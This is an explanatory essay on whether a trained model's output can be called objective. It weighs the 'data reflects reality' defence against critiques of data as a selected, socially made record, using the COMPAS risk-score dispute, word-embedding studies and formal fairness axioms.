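# Can an algorithm's output be called objective? The "data reflects reality" defence examined

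## What "objective" means, and how a trained model produces an output

A trained model is a mathematical rule that a computer fits to past records and uses to estimate answers for new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or which patient needs extra care. When critics call a model's output biased, its defenders often reply that the model learned from real-world data and its output only reflects what is there. This is the "data reflects reality" defence ("the defence" for short). *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) lists "neutrality and objectivity" among the common narratives about AI since the release of ChatGPT. Opinion was already split in 2018, when a Pew survey cited in Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* found that 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58% thought programs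 would always reflect it.

One of the best-known disputes of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to score defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida. According to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, white defendants' scores clustered at the low end of the scale, while Black defendants' scores were spread more evenly across it. Black defendants were also nearly twice as likely as white defendants to receive a high-risk score and then not reoffend, according to the summary in Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026). One of the reporters later wrote in The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* that the investigation had proved the tool biased. The tool's maker, Northpointe (now equivant), "unequivocally rejects" that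 conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. Northpointe argued that the scores predict equally well for both groups. ProPublica had also found this, with about 60% of the people rated higher risk going on to reoffend, whether they were Black or white.

ProPublica started with people who did not reoffend and asked how many had received a high score. Northpointe started with people who had high scores and asked how many reoffended. Both sets of figures can be correct at once. The "data reflects reality" defence is that the scores differ between the groups because the records differ, so the gap exists in the world and was not created by the tool. Whether that would make the scores objective depends on what "objective" means.

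### Four senses of "objective"

The philosopher Heather Douglas writes in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* that every use of the word "objective" conveys "I endorse this and you should too". Someone who calls a score objective is therefore asking other people to trust it. Douglas distinguishes eight grounds for asking for that trust. *Scientific Objectivity*, Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the literature into four broad conceptions of objectivity. The grounds that matter most for arguments about models are truth to the facts, a fixed procedure, freedom from value judgements, and agreement between independent observers or methods.

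Truth to the facts is the plainest of these senses. A claim is objective in this sense if it correctly describes the world, so it cannot be both objective and mistaken. A room may feel hot to one visitor and cold to another, but its temperature does not depend on either of them. The statement that a defendant has two earlier convictions is objective if the defendant has two. The defence needs only this ordinary idea that some statements are right whoever makes them. It does not need a "view from nowhere", a description wholly free of perspective, which philosophers dispute any human could give.

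An output can also be called objective because a fixed procedure produced it, without anyone's personal discretion. Douglas gives the example of a multiple-choice test, where every marker arrives at the same total once someone has made the answer key. In *The Image of Objectivity* (1992), the historians Daston and Galison describe a form of this ideal that relies on machines, which they call mechanical objectivity and date to the nineteenth century. Their evidence is the scientific atlas, a book of pictures that taught anatomists or botanists what a normal organ or a typical flower looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers were proud to choose and improve their specimens, because they believed expert judgement made a picture true to nature. Their successors came to distrust that judgement because it might let a favoured theory influence the drawing, so they turned to photographs and self-recording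 instruments.

They sometimes sacrificed accuracy for this. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of diseased and healthy organs in 1927, preferred photographs with crude colour to drawings, and left torn edges of tissue in the pictures to show that nobody had touched them up. Daston and Galison write that "nonintervention, not verisimilitude" was at the heart of the ideal. Judgement was still needed, because a reader faced with a series of unretouched individual specimens has to work out where the normal range ends, which the older atlas makers had done for their readers. In the early years of X-rays, surgeons feared that juries in malpractice suits would treat the images as infallible, although an operator who placed the plate badly could exaggerate a deformity.

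Administrators had a different motive for fixed procedures. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, restates the argument of the book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that professions and agencies bind themselves to strict rules of calculation when outsiders do not trust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, had to spell out its cost-benefit methods in detail because electricity companies, railways and rival agencies kept attacking its figures. In an interview in Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, Porter describes a merit of such rules, which is that nobody can get special treatment from an official who must follow them. That is a reason to prefer a formula to a capricious judge, but it is not evidence that the formula gives the right answer. When the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation fought over who should build a dam on the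 Kings River in California, each applied its own cost-benefit method, and they reached contradictory results. British actuaries had feared "uniform errors" a century earlier, when they resisted state rules for calculating insurance, according to a passage from Porter quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024).

"Objective" can also mean free from value judgements. Scientists who hold to this ideal try to keep moral and political preferences out of gathering and weighing evidence, though hardly anyone minds such preferences in the choice of a topic. Whether electrons carry a positive or a negative charge is an easy case, because no human interest except curiosity depends on the answer. Social statistics are harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of US social security payments, which the Nixon administration tied to the consumer-price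 index so that they would increase automatically instead of through political bargaining. This fixed procedure still contains a value judgement, because the index rests on the assumption that if a consumer prefers one bundle of goods to another, the preferred bundle is better for that consumer, which is a contestable view about what is good for people.

Douglas thinks the value-free ideal treats two demands as one. The first is that nobody should substitute wishes for evidence, which is hard to dispute. The second is that values should play no part in reasoning. Douglas rejects the second because somebody always has to decide which mistakes would be worse, which philosophers call the problem of inductive risk. Johnson finds that people can mean several things when they ask whether algorithms are value-free. They may be asking whether the data are free of human values, and Johnson thinks they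 obviously are not. They may be asking whether engineers make value-free design choices in practice. Or they may be asking whether an ideal engineer, immune to commercial pressure, could make such choices in principle, and Johnson goes on to dispute that possibility.

Finally, people call a finding objective when independent observers or methods agree on it. A birdwatcher who identifies a species by its colouring and then hears the matching song has better grounds for the identification than one who has only seen the bird. A local and a visitor from Mexico may disagree about whether a day in Durham is hot or cold, but both will accept that it was 21°C. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources are more independent. Douglas warns that observers who share a blind spot can agree and still be wrong, and that two methods may share a hidden source of error.

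Douglas argues that no sense of objectivity guarantees another. For example, suppose a bathroom scale shows 72 kg for someone who weighs 70 kg. The procedure is fixed, nobody's wishes affect the number, and a hundred people would agree on what the display shows, but the number is wrong. A hundred more readings would not reveal the fault, since they all depend on the same faulty spring, whereas a single weighing on a different scale probably would. Conversely, an experienced nurse could guess 70 kg by eye, using only personal judgement, and be right.

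Some of the defence's appeal seems to come from confusing these senses. A computer applies one formula to everybody, so its output is objective in the sense that it follows a fixed procedure. The listener then assumes that the output is also true to the facts, which needs a separate argument.

### From event to decision

Following a single case through a risk tool shows where each sense of "objective" applies. The example below is simpler than COMPAS, but any tool of this type involves the same steps.

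The process begins with an event, such as a man breaking into a car some months after his release from jail. A court would like to know in advance whether he will offend again. This property, the one people care about, is called the *construct*. Constructs are often impossible to observe directly. For example, nobody has a list of all the offences that people in Broward County commit.

Next, somebody has to record the event. The break-in becomes an entry in a court database if the car's owner calls the police, an officer makes an arrest, and a prosecutor files a charge, but each of these steps might not happen. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that analysts use in place of a construct, such as a new charge in place of a new offence.

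Developers then turn the records into a table with one row for each person. Some columns hold *features*, the facts the model will use to make its estimate, such as age or the number of earlier arrests. The developers choose which facts to include. A January 2018 journal article described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of those items concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

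One further column holds the *label*, the recorded answer that developers train the model to predict. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* checked how many of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 were charged with new crimes over the next two years, the same benchmark the tool's makers used. Even this simple label needs a definition. According to SADO's *Study Finds Race-related Errors in COMPAS Recidivism Algorithms* (2016), a notice from Michigan's state appellate defenders, the follow-up data ran to April 1, 2016. ProPublica excluded traffic tickets and some breaches of municipal ordinances, so a person with only a new speeding ticket counted as not having reoffended.

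Developers and their critics call the labels the *ground truth* when they treat them as the correct answers for training and scoring a model, whether or not the labels are right. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe's reply reanalysed ProPublica's data, so both parties used the same ground truth. They disagreed about which error rates mattered, but not about the label. ProPublica's account switches within a few sentences between people who "were arrested again", people who "went on to commit new crimes" and people "charged with new crimes". These groups differ, because someone can commit a crime without being arrested, and police can arrest someone who has done nothing.

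The *base rate* is the share of a group that has a given property. If 400 of 1,000 released defendants face a new charge within two years, the base rate of new charges is 40%. The table does not include the base rate of new offences, which could be higher or lower.

The computer then fits the model by searching for the rule that minimises the total error over all the rows. The formula that defines "total error" is called the objective function. ("Objective" here is a noun meaning "goal", and has nothing to do with objectivity.) Suppose 200 people have identical features, and 120 of them have a new charge (coded as 1) while the other 80 have none (coded as 0). The model must give all 200 the same estimate, p. If the developers measure error by squared differences, the total is 120(1 − p)² + 80p², which is smallest at p = 0.6, the share who faced a charge. If they measure it by plain differences,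 the total is 120(1 − p) + 80p, or 120 − 40p, which is smallest at p = 1. The same 200 rows give an estimate of 60% with the first formula and 100% with the second, and the computer has followed a fixed procedure both times. The Bennett School (2020), a public policy institute at Cambridge, makes the general point that the choice of objective function rests heavily on policy decisions, apart from any bias in the data.

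The defence is most convincing for the estimate of 0.6, which matches the table: six in ten of the people in those rows faced a new charge. But a court will read the estimate as a claim about offences rather than charges, and about a man who is not in the table. Philosophers of measurement describe this gap by distinguishing an instrument's indication, its raw reading, from the outcome, the claim about the world that someone infers from it. A second model trained on the same table would add little independent support for that inference, even if the two models agreed closely, much as repeated readings from one faulty scale add little support for the weight they show.

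A program then converts the estimate into a *score*, such as seven out of ten, and somebody uses it to make a decision, usually by applying a threshold. The man in the example counts as high risk if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7, although the evidence about him is the same. In Douglas's view, any such threshold reflects a value judgement, even if officials then apply it mechanically. Of the people the tool predicted would commit a violent crime, only 20% went on to do so by ProPublica's count. A judge who detained everyone with that prediction would hold four people with no later violent-crime charge for every one who had such a charge.

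## The case that a model trained on real data only reports the facts

The technology writer Daniel Miessler (2017) argues in *It's Not Bias When Artificial Intelligence Tells Us Something True and Uncomfortable* that algorithms are "only biased if they fail to represent reality". For Miessler, this happens when a model is trained on unrepresentative data, usually because of a sampling error, and a model trained on accurate data is not biased merely because people dislike the result. Miessler gives the example of a program that recommends a skin-whitening product to a woman in Shanghai. Critics in San Francisco might call the program biased against people of colour, but the woman wants the product, as do many women like her.

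A later essay on the same site, *Machine Learning Doesn’t Introduce Unfairness* (2019), applies the idea to lending. It calls a bank biased if a manager who does not want "those people" in the neighbourhood refuses a mortgage to someone who would very probably repay. Refusing people who really are likely to default, for reasons they could not help, such as their family and schooling, is unfair but not biased. The essay argues that machine learning "done properly" only uncovers this kind of unfairness, and that the remedy is to fix society rather than blame the tool. It also expects competition to encourage accuracy, because a lender that turns away good customers loses business to its rivals. That incentive is real, but it works poorly when lenders cannot see their mistakes, and an article from the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, points out that nobody can observe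 whether an applicant who was denied a loan would have repaid it.

Set out as an argument, the defence has three premises:

1. The records that a model learns from correspond to the facts.
2. The learning method adds nothing of its own to the records.
3. A true report does not become less objective because somebody finds it unwelcome.

If all three premises hold, the model's output is an objective report of the facts, even if people dislike it. But any one of the premises can fail while the other two hold.

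A model can faithfully report data that is wrong. In 2012 a Boston start-up launched StreetBump, a phone app that detected potholes from the jolts of a moving car. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?*, recounts that people in poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to own smartphones, so the app recorded too few potholes there. A program that only counted the reports would have reproduced the error.

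The method can add something even when every record is right. In one case, changing only the error formula moved the estimate for 200 people with identical features from 60% to 100%. In 2020 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed a model's errors on its training photographs. He was relying on the premise that the method adds nothing, but his explanation gave up the other premise, that the records are right.

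The premise about unwelcome truths is close to a truism if "objective" means true to the facts. It is weaker if calling a claim objective means asking others to trust it, as Douglas thinks. A claim that could do serious harm may need more support before anyone is entitled to ask for that trust, even though the harm doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

### Algorithms compared with human judgement

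Economists and computer scientists have made a more modest case than Miessler's. They compare models with the people who would otherwise decide, and find that the people often do worse. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at liberty. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, which a model can also learn to make from past cases.

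Comparing the model's decisions with a judge's is difficult because if the model would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, there is no record of how he would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this partly by using the more or less random assignment of cases to judges, which means strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because the behaviour of the lenient judge's 90 is on record, the researchers can let the model choose the ten riskiest of them for jail, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80, without guessing what any jailed person would have done.

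In one simulation, following the model's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Violent crime fell too, and the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. This is good evidence that human discretion was adding errors that a fixed procedure could remove. But the simulation followed the model's ranking exactly, whereas in most real courts a judge sees a score and then decides what to do. The result also shows only that a model can predict recorded outcomes better than judges do, not that the records are right.

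Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can also make discrimination easier to detect. A manager may lie about why a candidate was rejected, or may not know. With a model, an investigator can change the candidate's sex or schooling, run the program again and see whether the prediction changes. The investigator can also check which data the developers used and what they told the computer to optimise. These checks are possible only if developers keep the data and the model for inspection. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

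The same paper gives the best argument, subject to a condition, for the premise that the method adds nothing. It distinguishes the *trainer*, the program that fits a model to past cases, from the *screener*, the fitted model that rates new applicants. People choose the past cases, the outcome to predict and the list of possible predictors. The data then determine which predictors the screener uses and how much weight each one gets. If left-handed police officers have performed about as well as right-handed ones, the trainer will leave handedness out of the screener, whatever the programmer thinks of left-handed people.

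A police force that chooses arrests as the outcome to predict will get a screener that favours applicants who are likely to make many arrests and may pass over those who would have been better at winning residents' trust. Developers normally test a screener on past cases kept out of the training data, which shows whether it has learned a general pattern or only the quirks of the cases it was trained on. That test would not reveal a poor choice of outcome, because the held-out cases also use arrests as the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues expect bias to enter through human choices of this kind, and they call it naive, "even dangerous", to equate "algorithmic" with "objective".

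### Word associations and the share of women in occupations

Some of the most direct evidence that models track the world comes from research on word embeddings published between 2016 and 2018. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used ready-made vectors of 300 numbers each, derived from about 840 billion words of web text.

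Researchers compare two words by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To find out whether an occupation lies closer to women or to men, Caliskan and colleagues take its average cosine with a set of female words, such as "woman" and "girl", and subtract its average cosine with a set of male words. They then divide by the standard deviation of all these cosines, which is a measure of how spread out they are. For an occupation word w, female words A and male words B, the score is:

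s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) ÷ (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together)

Suppose "nurse" has cosines of 0.40 and 0.34 with two female words, and 0.32 and 0.26 with two male words. The averages are 0.37 and 0.29, a difference of 0.08. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four cosines, 0.05, gives a score of 1.6. A word closer to the male set would have a negative score.

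Caliskan and colleagues computed this score for 50 occupations and compared it with the percentage of women in each, using 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean all the points lay on a rising straight line. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. These correlations are strikingly high for a method that uses only which words occur near each other.

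However, a correlation does not show that the levels match. Imagine four occupations in which 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of workers are women, and a model that estimates 40%, 45%, 50% and 60%. The correlation is 1, because the estimates rise in a straight line with the true shares, but the estimate for the most male-dominated job is four times the true share. A model that estimated 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% would also have a correlation of 1, but it would exaggerate the differences between occupations. The scores in this study are not even percentages, so their levels cannot be checked against the true shares. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), grants that similarities between word vectors "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation".

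Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, came closer to comparing levels. They scored each occupation by whether its vector lay nearer to the average of the female words or of the male words. With vectors from Google News, the scores had a correlation of about 0.68 with women's share of each occupation in 2015 (on a logarithmic scale), and occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women scored as neutral. The researchers found much the same relationship in American texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990. In every decade, a score of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation in which about 12% of workers were women. As women's share of these occupations grew from the 1950s on, the average score moved towards neutral. But the researchers needed census data to learn that −0.05 corresponded to 12%, because the vectors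 contain no such percentages.

Garg and colleagues also checked whether the vectors reflect who actually does each job or which jobs people think of as male or female. Crowd workers in the United States had rated how stereotypically male or female various occupations seemed. Alone, these ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the vectors' scores, against 41% for the employment figures. When both were put into one statistical model, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the employment figures no longer made a significant difference. The raters may not have been typical Americans, and the two influences are hard to separate completely because stereotypes are partly based on who does the work. Still, the finding is evidence against treating text as a record of employment, since people write about nurses and engineers partly from experience and partly from stereotype.

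The correlation of 0.90 may also be unusually high. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared word associations for 62 occupations with official UK employment statistics and found a correlation of 0.57. The two studies used different countries, occupations and lists of gendered words, so it is hard to know which difference explains the gap. None of these figures apply to the answers of today's chatbots, whose language models also represent words as vectors but undergo much further training.

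The vectors capture attitudes as well as employment patterns. Caliskan and colleagues used the vectors to reproduce findings from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. Flowers lay closer to pleasant words than insects did, and European American first names lay closer to pleasant words than African American ones. These associations reflect the attitudes of the people who wrote the text, whereas the association between nursing and women reflects the share of nurses who are women. The same arithmetic produces both kinds of association, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes them. A reader needs another source, such as labour statistics, to know that the nursing association is accurate.

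### What you see is what you get, or we're all equal

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) also give a mathematical version of the premise about records in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They treat people as points in a space, where the distance between two points represents how much the two people differ for the purpose of a decision. In the *construct space*, distances depend on the properties that decision-makers care about, such as a college applicant's perseverance. In the *observed space*, they depend on what somebody has recorded, such as the applicant's answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The *decision space* holds the results, such as admission and rejection. Colleges want to base their decisions on the construct space, but a model can only use the observed space.

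*Distortion* is a measure of how far recording changes the distances between people. Formally, it is the smallest number ρ for which

|d(p, q) − d′(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ

for every pair of people p and q. Here d is distance in the construct space, f is the process that turns people into records, and d′ is the distance between two records. Suppose three applicants have true abilities of 60, 70 and 80, and score 61, 70 and 79 on a test. The true distances are 10, 10 and 20, and the recorded ones are 9, 9 and 18. The largest discrepancy is 2, so that is the distortion. If the ablest applicant was ill on the day and scored only 65, the distance between the weakest and the ablest would shrink from 20 to 4, and the distortion would be 16. Taking five points off everybody's score would not change the distortion at all, because it leaves the distances as they were.

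Friedler and colleagues' axiom "what you see is what you get" holds that the distortion between the construct space and the observed space is very small. This is close to the defence's premise about records, but it covers only comparisons between people, not levels. The rival axiom, "we're all equal", concerns only the construct space, and holds that groups defined by characteristics such as race or gender have almost the same distribution of the property in question. Some people believe this is factually true. Others accept that the groups may differ but want the decision to treat them as equal, because they attribute any difference to circumstances outside anyone's control, such as the quality of the local school. Both readings lead to the same mathematics, but evidence about the groups could refute only the factual one.

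Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, state the axioms more simply. "What you see is what you get" holds if the recorded value equals the construct, and "we are all equal" holds if the construct is statistically independent of group membership. Both can hold only if the records show no gap between groups.

The records themselves cannot settle which. Suppose police rearrest 40% of the released defendants in group A and 20% of those in group B. To keep things simple, assume that they never arrest an innocent person. The rearrest rate is then the share of people who reoffend multiplied by the share of reoffenders whom the police catch, and quite different situations produce the same figures:

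| Assumption | Group A: reoffend × caught | Group B: reoffend × caught | Rearrest rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What you see is what you get | 40% × 100% | 20% × 100% | 40% and 20% |
| We're all equal | 50% × 80% | 50% × 40% | 40% and 20% |
| Neither | 50% × 80% | 40% × 50% | 40% and 20% |

Each group has one known number and two unknown ones. More data would make the estimates of 40% and 20% more precise, but would not separate the factors behind them. Testing a model on new cases would not help either, because a model that predicts 40% and 20% matches the rearrest figures equally well in all three situations. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the records, such as a survey of how often people in each group offend.

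Yeom and Tschantz cite research that when Black and white Americans commit the same offence, police arrest the Black offenders more often, which counts against taking arrest records at face value. But they do not infer that the groups must be equal. They think neither assumption is likely to hold exactly in practice, and they propose a range of intermediate views that depend on how biased the records are.

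The answer also depends on which construct the data is meant to measure. An admissions office might reasonably think that exam results measure applicants' current preparation well but the potential they were born with poorly. It could then accept "what you see is what you get" for the first purpose and reject it for the second, based on the same exam results.

A rule that is fair under one axiom can be unfair under the other. Friedler and colleagues show that if what you see is what you get, a rule that treats people with similar records alike also treats similar people alike. If the records exaggerate the gap between two groups, the rule's decisions will exaggerate it too. A rule that gives both groups the same results avoids this if the groups are equal, but otherwise it puts members of the better-qualified group at a disadvantage.

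In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe both treated new charges as the ground truth, so both relied on the defence's premise that records reflect reality. Yeom and Tschantz argue that demanding equal error rates, as ProPublica did, makes sense if you assume "what you see is what you get". In their view, someone who believes "we're all equal" should instead demand that both groups receive high scores at the same rate.

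### The mirror comparison

Some critics of AI models also say that the models reflect the world. Xiang, head of AI ethics at Sony, writes that "AI is a mirror", and that asking whether humans or machines are more biased is like asking whether a person is more beautiful than their reflection. Xiang accepts that a dataset representative of the whole world would give a more accurate reflection, but adds that even a perfect mirror often shows something unflattering. The philosopher Shannon Vallor also used the metaphor in the title of a 2024 book, *The AI Mirror*.

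Miessler concludes from this that people should change society and stop blaming the tool, while Xiang concludes that developers should change the tool, by choosing its data more carefully or altering the goal that training optimises, or keep it out of some decisions. Widely used image collections show women cooking far more often than men, and models trained on them learn to associate cooking with women. Even if women do cook more, as a defender could reply, it does not follow that a program should use that fact to guess who is in a picture.

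So the comparison with a mirror supports neither conclusion without a further judgement about what the model is for. Miessler partly concedes this by allowing that a company may adjust outputs that offend people as "a product decision", but predicts that it would face fierce competition from companies that don't. Whether such adjustments make a model less accurate is now also a question for US regulation, because of a trade regulator's proposal on AI accuracy.

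The comparison to a mirror is also misleading in one respect. People can check a mirror's accuracy by looking directly at the things it reflects, but a judge cannot observe a defendant's chance of reoffending and can check a risk score only against more records.

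## The case that data is a selected and socially made record

If a judge can check a risk score only against more records, the value of that check depends on how people produce records. Historians, sociologists and media scholars who study this often object to the phrase "raw data", which suggests that data exists before anyone has interpreted it. In 2005 Geoffrey Bowker, who studies information systems, called raw data "both an oxymoron and a bad idea". *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), by the media researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford, also quotes the rest of his sentence, which recommends that "data should be cooked with care". The metaphor implies that some data is better prepared than other data.

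Bowker's phrase also gave Lisa Gitelman's collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013) its title. In the introduction, Gitelman and Virginia Jackson note that people talk as if data were collected, stored and processed, and only then interpreted. They think interpretation comes in at the start, because somebody has to decide what will count as data before anyone can collect it. Similarly, a camera can record light without an artist's hand, but a photographer still chooses where to point it.

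In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) apply the idea to categories, describing a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally the boxes would follow consistent principles, never overlap and cover everything, but Bowker and Star found no working system that did all this. Every category, they write, "valorizes some point of view and silences another". A school that sorts pupils by test scores, for instance, rewards some kinds of knowledge and overlooks others. They think such choices are unavoidable and call them "not bad, but dangerous", partly because people stop noticing a system that works smoothly.

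Other writers emphasise power more. In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein argue that data is a product of unequal social relations, so analysts need to know who collected it and in what circumstances. In *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane audited two large image collections used to train computer vision models and argues that they embed historical and structural injustices. One of them, Tiny Images, was withdrawn because of the audit.

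Besides questioning the accuracy of data, Birhane objects to using even an accurate record of an unjust society to sort people and predict what they will do. Miessler would say that a model trained on such a record was unbiased. Birhane also argues that nobody can predict complex behaviour with precision, even in principle. That may be true, but an imprecise prediction can still be better than the alternative, as Kleinberg and colleagues found when they compared a model with bail judges.

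### Whether the numbers speak for themselves

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that very large datasets would make theories of human behaviour unnecessary, "from linguistics to sociology". He thought the reasons people do things no longer mattered, because researchers could track what they do, and "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves".

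He was partly right. Caliskan and colleagues' word vectors correlated with the percentage of women in different occupations, although nobody had programmed in a theory of the labour market. But the researchers still had to think of comparing the vectors with employment statistics.

boyd and Crawford's answer to Anderson is a flat no. One of their reasons is that large datasets are full of accidental patterns. They cite a demonstration from 2007 in which changes in the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, correlated strongly with butter production in Bangladesh. Suppose an analyst compares the index with 1,000 unrelated series, and one in every 100 matches it closely by chance. The analyst will find about ten impressive matches, and a search through 100,000 series will find about 1,000. People dismiss the butter because they know something about what moves share prices, which is a theory,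 if a modest one.

Collecting more data also does not make up for what the collection process leaves out. In 2011 Twitter reported that 40% of its active users signed in only to read, so ten times as many tweets from the same accounts would have revealed nothing more about these users. Some people had several accounts, and programs ran others. Most researchers could get only about 10% or 1% of public tweets, and did not know how the company chose them.

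### The choices behind a hospital visit

Suppose a woman with chest pain goes to hospital, and a developer later uses the record of her visit to train a model that predicts heart disease. She is in the data because she went. Someone with the same pain who lives two hours away or fears the bill may stay at home and have no hospital record. Police records likewise depend on who comes into contact with the police.

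A firm's hiring data passes through two such filters. The firm receives applications only from people who saw the advertisement and thought they had a chance, and it learns how well applicants work only if it hires them. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) criticises standard methods for overlooking such missing outcomes.

Somebody also decides which questions go on the form. If it has a question about smoking but none about damp housing, a model trained on the forms can take smoking into account but not damp housing. The answers then have to fit the available categories. For illnesses and causes of death, these come largely from the International Classification of Diseases, which officials and doctors have revised about every ten years since the 1890s. Bowker and Star went through its archives in Geneva and found competing schemes rather than the growing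 agreement they had perhaps expected. Some cultures accept spirit possession as a cause of death but Western medicine does not, so the World Health Organization let officials record such a death under "non-existent disease".

Work can also go unrecorded because the form has no category for it. Bowker and Star followed a group of researchers at the University of Iowa who wanted hospital records to show what nurses do. "We were just thrown in with the cost of the room," one nurse said. The group listed 336 tasks, such as helping a patient to cough, and later added more than 50 others. Humour was one of the hardest to define, because it is difficult to say when a joke counts as treatment. A hospital that uses the list can see work that its records used to leave out, but it can also use the list to monitor its nurses more closely.

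The people who fill in the forms have their own motives. Most doctors find death certificates boring and of little clinical use, according to Bowker and Star. The work is also difficult. A 1927 manual on joint causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, which allow about 34 million pairs, and a complete guide to them would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. To cope, doctors fall back on favourite codes, which differ between regions. Autopsies are rare, and their results often differ from the code on the form. If the certificate is public, a doctor may also write "heart failure" for syphilis or "stroke" for suicide to spare the family.

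Money can also influence the choice of words. Bowker and Star mention research which found that psychiatrists use the official diagnostic manual's terms with one another and with their accounting departments, though they often do not believe in the categories. Job applicants have a simpler motive, since they try to look good on the form to get the job.

Finally, an analyst "cleans" the records by deciding which to keep and which variables to count. Suppose 1,000 patients came in with chest pain, and 100 of them were so ill that nobody stopped to weigh them. Half of those 100 died, as did nine of the other 900, so the true death rate is 5.9%. If the analyst drops every row with a missing weight, the calculated rate falls to 1%, even though every remaining figure is correct.

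boyd and Crawford call cleaning "inherently subjective". It does take judgement, but that doesn't make one choice as good as another. An analyst who asked the ward why the weights were missing would have kept the rows.

### Data as evidence for a claim

The philosopher Sabina Leonelli, in *What Counts as Scientific Data* (2015), accepts that people make data and does not see this as a problem. In Leonelli's account, something is data if it meets two conditions:

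1. People treat it as potential evidence for one or more claims about the world.
2. They can pass it around, so that others can examine it.

Leonelli calls this a relational account. Something is data only in relation to an inquiry, much as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else. A colony of genetically engineered mice can be data for a biologist studying how a gene affects behaviour, and so can photographs of the mice or samples of their blood.

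Before the American Civil War, slaveholders placed newspaper advertisements for people who had escaped. An essay in Gitelman's collection describes how campaigners against slavery, including the Grimké sisters, collected clippings from Southern newspapers and used them as evidence of its horrors. In Leonelli's terms, the advertisements became data for a claim their writers would have rejected. They were also good evidence, partly because slaveholders had no reason to exaggerate the cruelty of slavery. So a record made by people with an obvious interest and a bad purpose can still support a true conclusion.

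Leonelli rejects the more familiar view that data represents a fixed piece of reality. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, has defined data as "numbers, characters or images that designate an attribute of a phenomenon". Leonelli objects that scientists often collect data before they know what it will be evidence for, and that the same data can bear on several phenomena. boyd and Crawford's example of phone records fits this objection. The records may show that people spend more time with colleagues than with their spouses. This is decent evidence about who could catch flu from whom, but it does not show that those people care more about their colleagues.

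On this view, the claim that a model "only reports what the data contains" is incomplete because it leaves out what the data is supposed to be evidence for. The Broward County records are strong evidence about who faced new charges but weaker evidence about who committed new crimes. Calling a dataset biased without naming a use is just as incomplete. Leonelli's *What distinguishes data from models* (2019) adds that the amount of human intervention does not determine whether something serves as data, so showing that people shaped a record does not disqualify it as data.

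Leonelli holds that data in itself is neither true nor false. This suits a photograph or a blood sample, but an entry such as "charged on 3 May" is a statement, and a clerk can get it wrong. It seems better to ask separately whether an entry is correct and what it is evidence for. Leonelli also leaves it to scientists to judge which evidence is good, so her account gives no way by itself to distinguish a sound use of records from a poor one. The philosophers Alisa Bokulich and Wendy Parker keep the idea that data represents the world, but judge data by its fitness for a purpose.

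### The strong and modest forms of the argument

Critics sometimes put the case more bluntly. In a 2013 article quoted in the Social Media Collective's *The Hidden Biases in Big Data*, Crawford wrote, "Data and data sets are not objective; they are creations of human design." Taken literally, the argument is that no data is objective because people make all data and nothing people make is objective.

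A record can be made by people and still be objective in at least two of the senses that Douglas distinguishes. For example, people design a thermometer, choose its scale and decide where to hang it, so they make its readings as surely as a clerk makes a court record. Yet if it reads 21°C in a room at 21°C, the reading is true, and a visitor with a different thermometer can confirm it.

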